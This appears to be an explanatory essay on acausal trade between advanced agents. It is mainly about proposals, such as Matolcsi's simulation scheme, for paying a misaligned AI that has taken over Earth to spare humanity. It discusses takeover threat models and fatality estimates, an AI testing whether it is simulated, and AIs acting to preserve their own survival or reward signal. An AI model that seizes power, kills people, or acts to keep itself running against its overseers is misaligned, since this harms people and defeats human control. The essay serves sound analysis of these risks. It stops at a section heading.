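# Would acausal trade between advanced agents help or harm humanity?

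## What acausal trade is and how it could affect humans

Acausal trade is a bargain between agents who cannot communicate or affect one another, in which each does its part because it predicts that the other will do the same. People usually have in mind advanced AI systems, or civilizations that have built them, so far apart in the universe that no signal will ever pass between them. *Acausal trade*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, describes it as a "speculative form of cooperation", which is fair, since nobody has observed such a bargain between distant civilizations. The case for taking it seriously rests on thought experiments, some theorems about computer programs, and assumptions about cosmology.

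Acausal trade interests people who work on AI safety because humans might have a lot at stake in it. Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals give no intrinsic weight to what humans want, takes control of Earth. The standard example is the paperclipper, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and would use everything people need to live to make them. Some researchers expect that distant civilizations that care about creatures like humans would do something such an AI values in return for it sparing them. Others fear that distant agents would make threats or trade for things that are terrible for humans. Still others think acausal trade would make almost no difference to anyone on Earth.

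### From inference to action

Acausal trade is the proposal that two agents who can't reach each other can still make the exchange they would agree to if they met. For example, suppose one agent wants gold monuments but lives where iron is plentiful and gold is scarce. The other wants paperclips but lives where gold is plentiful and iron is scarce. Each cares about its goal wherever it is achieved, so the first agent values a monument in the second agent's region even though it will never see it. If they met, they would agree that the first makes paperclips in the iron region and the second builds monuments in the gold region.

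The first agent begins by estimating the probability that the second exists. It can't observe the second agent directly, so it relies on what it knows of physics and of how minds with various goals arise. The blog post *Acausal trade* models the situation as a set of rooms. Each room has some probability of containing an agent, each agent can act only inside its own room, and none can be sure that the others exist. Any agent may give up a little of what it wants to produce something that another wants.

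Next, the first agent predicts the second agent's policy, hoping to find a rule of the form "if you would make paperclips, I build monuments". Such a rule is an offer if the action in its second half leaves the recipient better off than if the offering agent had ignored the recipient. A threat is a policy of harming another agent unless that agent complies, even though carrying out the harm leaves the threatening agent worse off.

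The first agent then decides whether to make the paperclips. Suppose they would use enough iron to build one monument, and a partner would build ten monuments in return. If the agent sees a 20% chance that there is a partner whose choice depends on its own, the expected return is two monuments for one, so it makes the paperclips. At a 5% chance, the expected return is only half a monument, so it keeps its iron. The second agent goes through the same steps, and neither ever gets confirmation that the other did its part.

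Acausal trade works only if the distant party's prediction depends, in some sense, on what the agent actually does, and most of the difficulty comes from that condition. *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an introduction for newcomers, gives the example of an old civilization that cared a great deal about having apples in particular places. Its descendants might give fifty dollars to a charity if somebody puts an apple in the right spot. A commenter objected that this example is too easy, because the descendants can come and look, so the apple simply causes the donation. If they couldn't look, they could only guess whether the apple was there, and if they were going to donate based on that guess anyway, whoever has the apple may as well eat it. Decision theorists disagree about whether any non-causal dependence should matter to a rational agent.

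### The prisoner's dilemma under three decision theories

Game theorists argued over this kind of dependence in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma long before anyone spoke of acausal trade. Two players in separate rooms each choose, once, to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument for cooperating back to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. The argument is that two players who know each other to be rational will reason alike and so choose alike, and both would rather have 3 than 1. Douglas Hofstadter took up the idea in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column and named it superrationality. The LessWrong wiki's entry on acausal trade, which dates from March 2012, extends the idea to agents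 with quite different goals.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal consequences are best. Let q be the chance that the other player cooperates, which the first player cannot change. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q, and defecting has an expected payoff of 5q + (1 − q), which is always larger by 1 + q. So a CDT agent defects, even against a psychological twin who thinks exactly as it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defends that verdict on the grounds that cooperating with a twin is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the twin is cooperating but does not cause the twin to cooperate.

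Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, including news about agents who reason the same way. Here, p is the probability that both players make the same choice. Cooperating brings 3 if the choices match and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 3p. Defecting brings 1 if they match and 5 otherwise, so its expected value is p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is therefore worth more when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

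That figure is hard for humans to reach. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reports giving the game, with these same payoffs in dollars, to twenty of his friends. Each sent in a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others. He had expected most of them to see that sound reasoning must lead them all to the same answer, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Of the 190 possible pairs, 106 (56%) made the same choice, so clever people in the same situation do not automatically choose alike. This percentage is only a rough estimate of p, since two people who reach a decision by the same route may match far more often than two friends at random, and copies of one computer program more often still.

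Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes logical decision theory (LDT) as a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The best-known member is functional decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and its twin to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, they will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, so it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different sum while the other's answer stays the same. An LDT agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its twin therefore compares the outcome if both cooperate to the outcome if both defect, and cooperates.

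When an LDT agent is less certain that the other player is its twin, its calculation is much like EDT's. Suppose the other player runs the same procedure with probability r, and is otherwise equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever the agent chooses. Cooperating is then worth 3r + 1.5(1 − r) and defecting r + 3(1 − r), so the agent cooperates when r is above 3/7. At that threshold, the probability that both players make the same choice is 3/7 plus half of the remaining 4/7, or 5/7, which is also the threshold for EDT.

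EDT and LDT can disagree when a correlation comes from something other than a shared decision procedure or a prediction. In the imaginary smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An EDT agent is usually said to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, though some philosophers have built versions of EDT that smoke. An LDT agent smokes, because the lesion neither runs its decision procedure nor predicts its choice. Similarly, an EDT agent may treat any reliable correlation with a distant stranger as grounds for a deal, while it matters to an LDT agent whether the stranger is actually computing or modelling its choice.

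### Partners who predict

The gold-rich agent in another galaxy doesn't have to be its partner's twin, or resemble it at all, as long as it can predict what the partner will do. Philosophers study this situation using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor leaves $1,000 in a transparent box. She puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she has predicted that the player will leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing if she has predicted that the player will take both boxes. She leaves before the player chooses. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in the opaque one. EDT and LDT agents take only the opaque box, even if the predictor is rather poor. If she is right with probability a, taking one box is worth an average of $1,000,000 × a, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − a) + $1,000, so taking one box is better when a is above 50.05%.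 In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold was 71%. The required accuracy falls as the potential gain grows relative to what the agent gives up, so very weak prediction can be enough if the deal is sufficiently lopsided.

Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They can also grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a rational person who expects the problem should cultivate, before the prediction, a disposition to take one box. This reasoning does not apply to acausal trade, because the disposition helps by causing the later prediction, and a CDT agent's dispositions have no effect on partners beyond its causal influence. A consistent CDT agent therefore has no reason to trade with those partners unless it suspects that it is running inside somebody's simulation.

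Another worry is that two predictors who simulate each other may never finish, because each simulation would have to contain another. Barasz and colleagues found a way to avoid this for programs that can read each other's code. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The programs' code is enough to prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable,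 and both programs find a proof and cooperate. They can do so even if they are worded differently or written in different programming languages, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a setup close to the cosmic case. Two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so neither has any causal effect on the other. Even if a different program replaced the second FairBot, it could not defect while the first FairBot cooperates, because that pair of outputs is logically impossible.

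These results remove the suspicion that acausal trade is incoherent, but they leave open whether distant agents could know enough about each other to trade. FairBot receives its opponent's source code as an input, but no one could send an alien's source code across the cosmic horizon. Another commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objected mainly that the partners know only what each can deduce about the other from its general picture of the world, and that there are far too many possible partners to model. A third raised a problem familiar from Pascal's wager, that for every imagined partner who wants apples in a certain spot, there may be a rival who wants that spot empty. One answer is that a powerful civilization could learn about possible partners by running simulations. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* proposes that a trader would simulate worlds like present-day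 Earth to learn who ends up with power after advanced AI arrives, what they value, and whether they are willing to trade. That would give the trader statistics about kinds of partner, which is much less than FairBot knows about its opponent.

Agents who trade in this way do so for gain, not out of kindness. Suppose an LDT agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it. The rock "cooperates" whatever the agent decides, so the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, and it defects, as CDT and EDT agents would. Barasz and colleagues built a formal version of this case using programs. CooperateBot always cooperates, and FairBot wastefully cooperates back. PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent would also defect against a program that always defects, so it cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. An LDT agent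 will cooperate with the rock if it expects to deal mostly with others who shun anyone that defects against rocks. Without such observers, an agent gets cooperation only by making its own behaviour depend on what the other side does, so people who would behave the same way whatever an AI or an alien did are in the same position as the rock.

### Bargains from before the facts were in

Some proposed deals work only if the agents are updateless, meaning that they act on the policy they would have chosen before learning certain facts about their situation. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents with different goals gets 100 units of matter, and each agent values what it receives at the square root of the amount, so each further unit adds less value than the one before. With no deal, each expects half of √100, which is 5. If both follow the policy "whoever wins gives half away", each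 is certain to get √50, about 7.1, so both prefer the policy before the toss. After the toss, the winner has a value of 10 and would lose some of it by sharing. An ordinary agent would therefore keep everything, but an updateless one would still share. If value were proportional to matter, each agent would expect 50 with or without the deal, so neither would have a reason to make it.

How far back an agent should go in its reasoning is controversial. An agent that wants paperclips might, in principle, reason from a point before it knew it would want them. *Acausal trade* excludes such "trade before existence", on the view that an agent owes nothing to the goals it might have had. Dropping that restriction could change the subject radically, since in the limit every agent would serve the same average of all possible goals.

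### Where the partners are supposed to be

Acausal trade matters only if there is somebody to trade with, and the usual candidates come from assumptions that nobody has established. The most conservative assumption is that the universe is very large or infinite and contains vast numbers of civilizations in regions that can never exchange signals. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers this probable and adds that some of those civilizations would be very similar to ours. The paper is about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which is closely related to acausal trade. In ECL, an agent serves other agents' values because its choice to do so is evidence that similar distant agents serve its own.

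Trading partners could also come from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into parallel branches, each with a weight that works like a probability. The partners might then be other versions of Earth, including some where humans built an AI that does what they want. Physicists have not settled on this interpretation. The boldest assumption is that agents can also trade with other possible worlds, with different histories or different laws of nature. An agent might do this because it believes such worlds are real, or because it is updateless enough to bargain as if it had not yet learned which worlds are real.

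The partners must also care about what happens in places they cannot causally affect. Humans often care about distant places, and some give money to strangers in countries they will never visit. An AI that wanted only a high reading on its own reward counter would gain nothing from distant paperclips or monuments, so it would have no reason to trade for them.

Aliens also appear in these debates as ordinary trading partners, a role that is easy to confuse with their role in acausal trade. An AI that spreads out from Earth would take over much of the reachable universe, meaning the matter an Earth-based civilization could collect before meeting the cosmic horizon or other civilizations. It may find neighbours at the edge. If it has kept some humans alive, or stored scans of their brains, in the hope of selling them to these neighbours, the two sides can inspect what they are trading and exchange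 it directly. Such a sale might matter a great deal to the humans, but it could happen even if every agent followed CDT. The distinction is subtler for galaxies that the expansion of space has carried out of reach but whose old light still arrives. What a civilization sees in that light could help it guess who lives there now, but a bargain with them would still be acausal because neither side's choices can affect the other.

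### Where humans stand in a deal

Humans could take part in acausal trade. A civilization that fared well after the arrival of advanced AI might adopt a policy of making some paperclips for AIs elsewhere that value them, provided those AIs spare the humans in their power. This would be difficult, because the humans must be able to predict the AIs' policy, or have machines that can, and must make their own conduct depend on it.

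Humans could benefit from a deal between other agents. For example, an alien civilization might do something that a paperclip-maximizing AI values, in exchange for the AI leaving humans alone. Humans might never learn why they were spared. The outcome wouldn't depend on whether anyone on Earth understands decision theory, but on how many distant agents care about humans, how much they would give up to help, and what they would want done for humans.

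Humans could also be what is traded. An agent might want human minds to study or display, or might want them to suffer, perhaps as leverage against a third agent that would hate to see it. A trade can also benefit humans while treating them as goods. For example, an agent might trade to have a few thousand humans preserved in their natural habitat, which would save their lives but also keep them like animals in a zoo. Whether such a trade is good for the humans depends on whether the agent wants for them what they would want for themselves.

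### Help or harm, compared with what

Whether a given deal is good for humanity depends on whether one measures the survival of people now alive, the quality of the long-run future across all usable matter and time, or the amount of suffering. These measures can conflict, so any claim that acausal trade is good or bad for humans has to specify which one it uses. An AI that only wants to make paperclips might agree to leave Earth alone in a trade and convert everything else. Everyone now alive would survive, but nearly all of the long-run future's potential value would be lost. A deal could also kill nobody and still fill part of space with miserable simulated minds. Even a future of vast wealth and many contented people could contain more total suffering than an empty one, simply because it has so many more minds.

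The claim also needs a baseline, and the sensible one is the same world without acausal trade. That world has the same aliens and the same AIs with the same goals, but every agent acts as though nobody beyond its reach were predicting it. Comparing with today's world would be misleading. If a paperclip-maximizing AI would otherwise have killed everyone, and trade with distant agents leads it to spare one city, then trade saved that city. Suppose instead that an AI that shares human goals would have devoted all its resources to people, but trade leads it to give a tenth of them to strangers' projects. People lose that tenth, and the loss has to be weighed against whatever the strangers do in return.

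In bargaining theory, the outcome that follows if there is no compromise is called the disagreement point. Treutlein finds it surprisingly hard to specify for agents who never actually bargain. The natural choice is to assume that each agent would pursue its own values. But agents might instead adopt a nasty default to improve their bargaining position, and the resulting deals can leave some of them worse off than if everyone had just pursued their own values. An assessment of how acausal trade affects humans should count these nasty defaults among its effects, not as part of the baseline. It should also count harm to bystanders. In Treutlein's model, two players who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and humans could well be the third player.

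## The case that distant civilizations would pay an AI to spare humanity

If a misaligned AI took complete control of Earth and had no reason to keep people alive, they would probably all die. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) expects this to happen mostly as a side effect of industry, for example because the AI boils the oceans or takes the planet apart for material. Acausal trade could therefore help a great deal by giving the AI a reason to spare people. Earth is a tiny part of what such an AI could reach, so a modest offer from distant civilizations might be enough to make it leave the planet alone.

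David Matolcsi's 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, gives the most concrete plan for making that payment. The payers are humans in luckier branches, or in distant civilizations much like ours, who built an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match theirs.

### Paying simulated AIs

Under Matolcsi's plan, if one of these civilizations spreads through much of its reachable universe, it uses a small share of the resources it gains to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world but hasn't yet built much smarter successors. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the civilization could use real planets under fake stars, where life would evolve and build an AI while tiny robots watched.

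In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over, and the civilization watches how it behaves. To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, which it may use as it likes so long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it harms people instead, the simulators stop it, and it gets at most a server to run on.

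The AI must rewrite itself before it is smart enough to find out whether its world is real, and trying to find out counts as breaking the rules. The timing matters because belief in simulators may not last. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an AI that never sees its simulators intervene could gradually stop believing in them. Matolcsi expects the same of an AI that spreads to other stars, because a simulation of so much space will seem less and less plausible to it. But by then it will already have made itself unable to harm the humans on Earth.

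Now suppose a misaligned AI takes over the real Earth. It can't tell that it is real. It may have read about the plan or worked it out. If successful civilizations simulate many takeovers, most AIs in its position are in simulations. Sparing people then looks like a good bet, so it spares them, though it never receives a reward.

Matolcsi says that this is basically acausal trade under another description. The civilization that pays and the AI that spares real humans never interact. The AI acts on a prediction that civilizations like that one pay AIs like itself, and the civilization pays because it expects AIs elsewhere to make that prediction. He finds it easier to think in terms of simulations, but he likes the language of trade as a reminder that survival has to be paid for. Despite the title of his post, the plan involves no trick, because humans who succeeded pay for humans who failed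 with planets they could have used themselves.

The simulations give even an AI that follows CDT a reason to cooperate, because if it is in one, sparing people would cause the payment. Greenblatt also mentions simulations as a way to trade with AIs that are naive about decision theory. The humans who pay, however, cannot cause a real AI in another branch to have spared anyone, so they need EDT or LDT to see a point in paying, unless they just want to keep a promise.

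### From Nelson's promise to anthropic capture

The earliest version that Matolcsi knows of is a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Nelson imagined a rogue AI whose goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn Earth into computer hardware. He proposed that people publicly promise in advance that, if they ever had a friendly AI, they would ask it to recreate the rogue one, with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy until it was about to decide whether to destroy mankind. They would let the copy finish its calculation if it spared mankind, and shut it down before it finished if it didn't. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy, so it might hold back. Nelson gave this a low but non-zero chance of working.

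Nick Bostrom later discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". As *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) summarizes it, an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals may behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward if it thinks it may well be in a simulation. Nelson's AI fits that description because it wants only to complete a single finite calculation, which a simulator can easily allow.

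An AI with insatiable goals is harder to influence in this way. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* explains that such an AI may think it is probably in a simulation and still act as if it weren't, because it could achieve so much more in the real world that even a small chance of being there outweighs everything else. A paperclipper, for example, would choose a chance to turn a whole universe into paperclips over pleasing its simulators.

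Matolcsi's version avoids this problem by asking for very little and offering real planets in return. A real paperclipper that spares Earth gives up one planet and can still convert everything else. A simulated one that spares Earth gets ten real planets, more than the real one gave up. The same method couldn't secure half the universe for humans, because the civilizations making the offer would have to give more than half of their own.

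### The price of a planet

Let p be the probability the AI assigns to being in one of these simulations. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability p and loses one planet with probability 1 − p. The deal is therefore worth taking when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. At even odds, the AI expects to gain five planets and lose half of one. With a reward of k planets, the threshold is 1/(k + 1), so a reward of 100 planets lowers it to just under 1%.

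The value of p depends on how often civilizations succeed and how many simulations they run. Suppose that 10 in every 100 build an aligned AI and the other 90 lose control to a misaligned one. If each successful civilization simulates one takeover, there are 10 simulated takeovers for every 90 real ones. An AI that can't tell whether its own takeover is simulated should put p at 10%, which is just enough. If only one civilization in 100 succeeds, it has to run ten simulations and give away 100 planets to get the same result.

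An AI that values planets in proportion to their number doesn't care how the total prize is divided among simulations. It would respond the same way to one simulation offering 100 planets as to ten offering ten each. Matolcsi accepted this in the comments under his post, but he would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over may not strictly maximize expected value. Like many people, it might care more about its chance of being in a simulation than about the size of the prize.

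Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, objected that a victorious AI could run simulations too. If it ran enough of them, and none rewarded kindness, its younger self could be confident that it would lose nothing by killing everyone. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources and that the outcome depends on how much each side offers. Some humans would give far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that only wants planets would never give up more than one to avoid losing one, so he expects the humans to outbid it.

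Sparing humanity may require an AI to give up more than one planet, however. The fastest way for it to spread through space might be to turn all of Earth into a factory, in which case keeping people alive would slow it down. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If other civilizations are expanding towards ours and would take the space first, he puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million per year. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would give up well under a billionth of its resources in total.

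Matolcsi believes that enough people care about their friends and families to raise one part in ten million of a successful civilization's resources. By Ord's figure, this is 500 times what a year's delay would lose, so the deal would work if about one civilization in 500 succeeded. If expanding neighbours make the loss as large as Matolcsi allows, about one in 11 would have to succeed. Nate Soares, a prominent sceptic whose arguments prompted the post, suspects that the odds of success could be astronomically lower.

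### Who would be willing to pay

If one civilization in ten succeeds, then out of every hundred, the ten that succeed give up 100 planets in total to save 90. They must give up more than they save, because an AI that values planets in proportion to their number will accept only if it expects to get back more than it gives up. Civilizations that value planets the same way must therefore lose from the deal. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being and thinks ten flourishing planets are worth ten times as much as one, would normally refuse.

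The calculation is different for civilizations that value each additional planet less than the last. Suppose they value what humans have in each world at the square root of the number of planets. A civilization with 10²⁰ planets that gives away ten of them loses about half a billionth of a unit of value, while one inhabited planet in a world that would otherwise have none adds a whole unit. Under this assumption, the trade would be well worth making even if the civilization had to give away a million times as many planets.

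Matolcsi himself would pay because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, which matters much more to him than a few extra planets for an already vast civilization. He also has some sympathy for the total utilitarian view that losing everything except Earth would still be a huge tragedy, so he wants people to keep trying to prevent a takeover by normal means. If the successful civilization lets its members use their own resources as they see fit, a small minority could cover the whole cost of the plan without everyone else's agreement.

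Matolcsi has drawn up a list of rewards. An AI that leaves humans alone gets ten planets, minus a deduction in proportion to how many people it killed while taking over. It gets two if it permanently leaves at least some humans alive and free. It also gets two if it kills everyone physically but runs scans of their brains in a virtual world, provided the copies are conscious. It gets ten more for improving Earth in ways that people like Matolcsi would approve of and the inhabitants don't really mind. Nobody has to define an ideal future, because Matolcsi expects the AI to guess what its simulators want, much as it learned in training to predict which answers humans would approve of.

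Alien civilizations could also pay. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources and that much of it cares about not being exterminated. Some of these beings might pay to rescue strangers, and others as a kind of insurance, because they could have been the ones who lost control of their AI. Even if evolved life controlled only a thousandth of all resources, he thought, preventing the worst of the slaughter would be pretty cheap. If it cost a billionth of all resources, such beings would have to spend about a millionth of what they own. No one has evidence about how aliens spend their resources, but the price is so low that a wide range of guesses leads to the same conclusion.

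A bigger difficulty is that other simulators may want other things. *A testable framework for AI alignment* cites an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that people who suspect they are simulated have some reason to plan less for the future, make themselves fun to watch and worry less about others. An AI that expected simulators who wanted entertainment would have no particular reason to be gentle, and some simulators might even reward harm. Matolcsi admits that the AI could become so unsure of what its simulators want that it ignores them. He thinks this unlikely, since a successful humanity has at least as good a reason to simulate Earth as a misaligned AI that conquered it. But that comparison leaves out all the aliens who might be curious about Earth for their own reasons.

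Some AIs would also want things that no decent civilization could give them. Matolcsi imagines one that loves hunting foxes. The distant civilizations might offer it thirty planets instead of ten if it hunts robot foxes that can't feel anything. If an AI's goals were so cruel that no such compromise existed, it would have nothing to gain by cooperating and would probably destroy Earth.

The simulations could themselves cause suffering, because a realistic takeover might have conscious victims. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to have no consciousness, or to be played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If the AI would notice the difference, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have existed. These substitutes wouldn't work for the AI itself, because if no simulated AI were conscious, a conscious AI would know that it was real.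 Any estimate of the suffering caused by acausal trade would have to include what happens to both the humans and the AIs in these simulations.

### AIs that would sell for less

Many possible AIs would be easier to bargain with than a paperclipper. Some might care only about surviving or protecting their reward signal, and others might want to complete an enormous but finite task. They would gain almost nothing from one more planet in the real world, while being shut down in a simulation would be a disaster for them. Matolcsi thinks humans could ask such an AI not only to spare them but also to build an aligned successor and hand over power to it. Before the handover, the old AI would add a safeguard that makes the successor protect it and leave it room to finish its task.

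The distant civilizations reward a simulated AI with a chance of survival. It is certain to survive if it hands over power, has a 50% chance if it merely spares people, and has at most a 25% chance if it harms them needlessly. Suppose the AI would be sure to survive in the real world if it kept power, and that handing over power would lower its chance of survival there by d. If p is the probability that it is in a simulation, handing over power rather than merely sparing people raises its overall chance of survival by 0.5p and lowers it by (1 − p)d. At even odds of being in a simulation, the AI should hand over power if d is below 50%. Even when p is only 1/11, it should do so if d is below 5%.

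Rewarding AIs for handing back power could encourage takeover attempts, since an AI that never tried to seize power would have nothing to hand back. Matolcsi therefore adds a rule for a capable AI that deliberately lets its makers train it to share their goals. The simulators would save a copy of the AI from before the training changed its values, revive it later, and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then gave up power.

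Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about an AI that conquers the universe, runs many simulations of its own early life and grants eternal life to every copy. Such an AI might prefer that plan to trusting a successor. He still expects it to leave people alive, because this takes so few resources and makes the AI more likely to survive if humans are the ones simulating it.

### How many people would live

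Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal human extinction. He calls this guess very speculative. He disagrees with people who think everyone would almost certainly die, but he also wrote the notes to explain why he was more pessimistic than someone else.

He thinks industrial expansion has a 15% chance of killing everyone, which is the largest part of the extinction risk. An AI that wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them, adds about 4%. The takeover itself adds about 5% if industry doesn't kill everyone, because an AI may find it easier to seize or keep power by killing huge numbers of people. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly a quarter of the population to the expected deaths.

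Payment matters mainly to the danger from industry. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these estimates imply a chance of around 70% that a small motive exists and is enough. The motive could come from the AI itself, if it cares slightly about humans, or from outsiders who compensate it through acausal trade, ECL, simulations, or ordinary trade with aliens it meets later.

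Greenblatt doesn't say how much of the 85% comes from each source, so his figures can't show how many lives acausal trade would save. Someone who expected AIs to care slightly about humans anyway could ignore acausal trade and remain almost as hopeful, but a reader who expected no such care would have to rely almost entirely on such trade for hope. Greenblatt finds it unclear how the simulation version would work out.

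Payment could persuade an AI to spare Earth when a mild preference for doing so might not. In a comment under Greenblatt's notes, one reader objected that an AI could care slightly about Earth and still destroy it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly preferred a living Earth could have a much stronger preference for an extra galaxy. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of all resources. Whoever is right, distant civilizations can avoid the problem by offering the AI more galaxies than it would lose by sparing Earth. The AI would then spare Earth to get more of what it wants most, even if it had no diminishing returns and no fondness for people.

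A small motive to spare humanity could still fail for other reasons. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seems like a large loss. Several AIs might be racing each other to expand, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or the AI might neglect to act on the motive. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations are bad at carrying out very minor goals that take very few resources and have nothing to do with their main work.

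Even an AI that fully accepts the deal may kill a great many people while taking over. Matolcsi warns that it could be in a rush to take control before humans or rival AIs stop it, and that weapons of mass destruction might be the surest way. Ord's figures imply a reachable universe of about 15 billion galaxies. If each has around a hundred billion stars, raising the chance of winning them by one in a million is worth more than a quadrillion stars to a paperclipper outside a simulation. A penalty of a few planets won't deter an AI from doing so unless it is almost certain that it is in a simulation. Matolcsi doubts that such an AI would bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but his plan wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if that helped it win.

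The survivors might not live as they would wish, either. An AI with only a small motive to keep people alive could destroy the biosphere and move them into a shelter. It could also scan their brains and keep only the digital copies. Greenblatt thinks this might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, compared with less than a billionth for preserving Earth. He counts people as dead if the AI scanned them without their consent and they wouldn't accept it on reflection. The terms of the trade therefore matter as well as the amount, which is why Matolcsi would offer five times as much for leaving humanity unharmed on Earth as for preserving it only in digital form.

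### Whether anyone can promise to pay

Matolcsi says that if he lives to see a successful future, he is willing to put a lot of his own resources into the simulations. He wrote the post mainly so that a future AI might read it and learn that some humans do intend to pay.

In the most popular comment on Matolcsi's post, Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, advised against making this promise. He thought people should commit only to thinking carefully about the argument once advanced AI has arrived, and then carrying out the scheme if it still seems good. He wrote that acausal trade is potentially really scary and that unnecessarily strong commitments are unwise. Matolcsi agreed that he shouldn't make a blanket promise while nobody knows how to handle blackmail in such bargains, but he worried about leaving the decision entirely to his future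 self. After a million years of safety, giving ten planets to a paperclipper might seem absurd to him, and with nothing at stake, he might think carefully and decide that he was a total utilitarian. He suggested a narrower promise, to go ahead if no serious new downsides appear and the benefits and drawbacks still look about the same as they did in 2024.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that anyone could make such a promise. He thought that nothing people do today would bind their successors after advanced AI arrives, and that Matolcsi's argument is much weaker because nobody knows whether those successors will pay. Another commenter, Alexey Turchin, replied that the young AI won't know either, so it will put the chance at one half and still want the deal. One half is arbitrary, but the deal can still be worthwhile to the AI at a much lower chance if the civilizations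 that do pay give more. If only one successful civilization in ten pays, it has to pay ten times as much as it would if they all did. Greenblatt thought that a commitment was unnecessary except under fairly narrow assumptions. This makes sense if the AI is good at predicting what successful civilizations do, because it would not need their promises.

Dai compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought the comparison helped his own case, because a rich adult who had solemnly promised to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures would usually do so. Dai asked why future people would feel they owed their former selves anything. He added that money has diminishing returns today partly because people run out of useful things to do with it. Future utilitarians who could turn resources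 directly into whatever they value would not have this limit, so giving up even one hundred-millionth would be a much bigger sacrifice for them.

The successful humans are in the same position as the agent who has won the coin toss and must decide whether to share. If the branches or distant worlds where humanity failed exist, the successful humans may pay because they care about the people there. If there is only one real world, those people never existed, and only an updateless agent would pay for them. Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory. He wrote in his exchange under Matolcsi's post that if his future self follows something like it, he will do so because it seems right to him then, not because he once made a commitment.

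Dai's doubts are a good reason not to count on any one person's promise, including Matolcsi's. But they would make the plan fail only if almost everyone who controls resources after a success came to feel the same way, because by Matolcsi's figures the payers need just one part in ten million of their civilization's resources.

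## The case that humans would gain almost nothing

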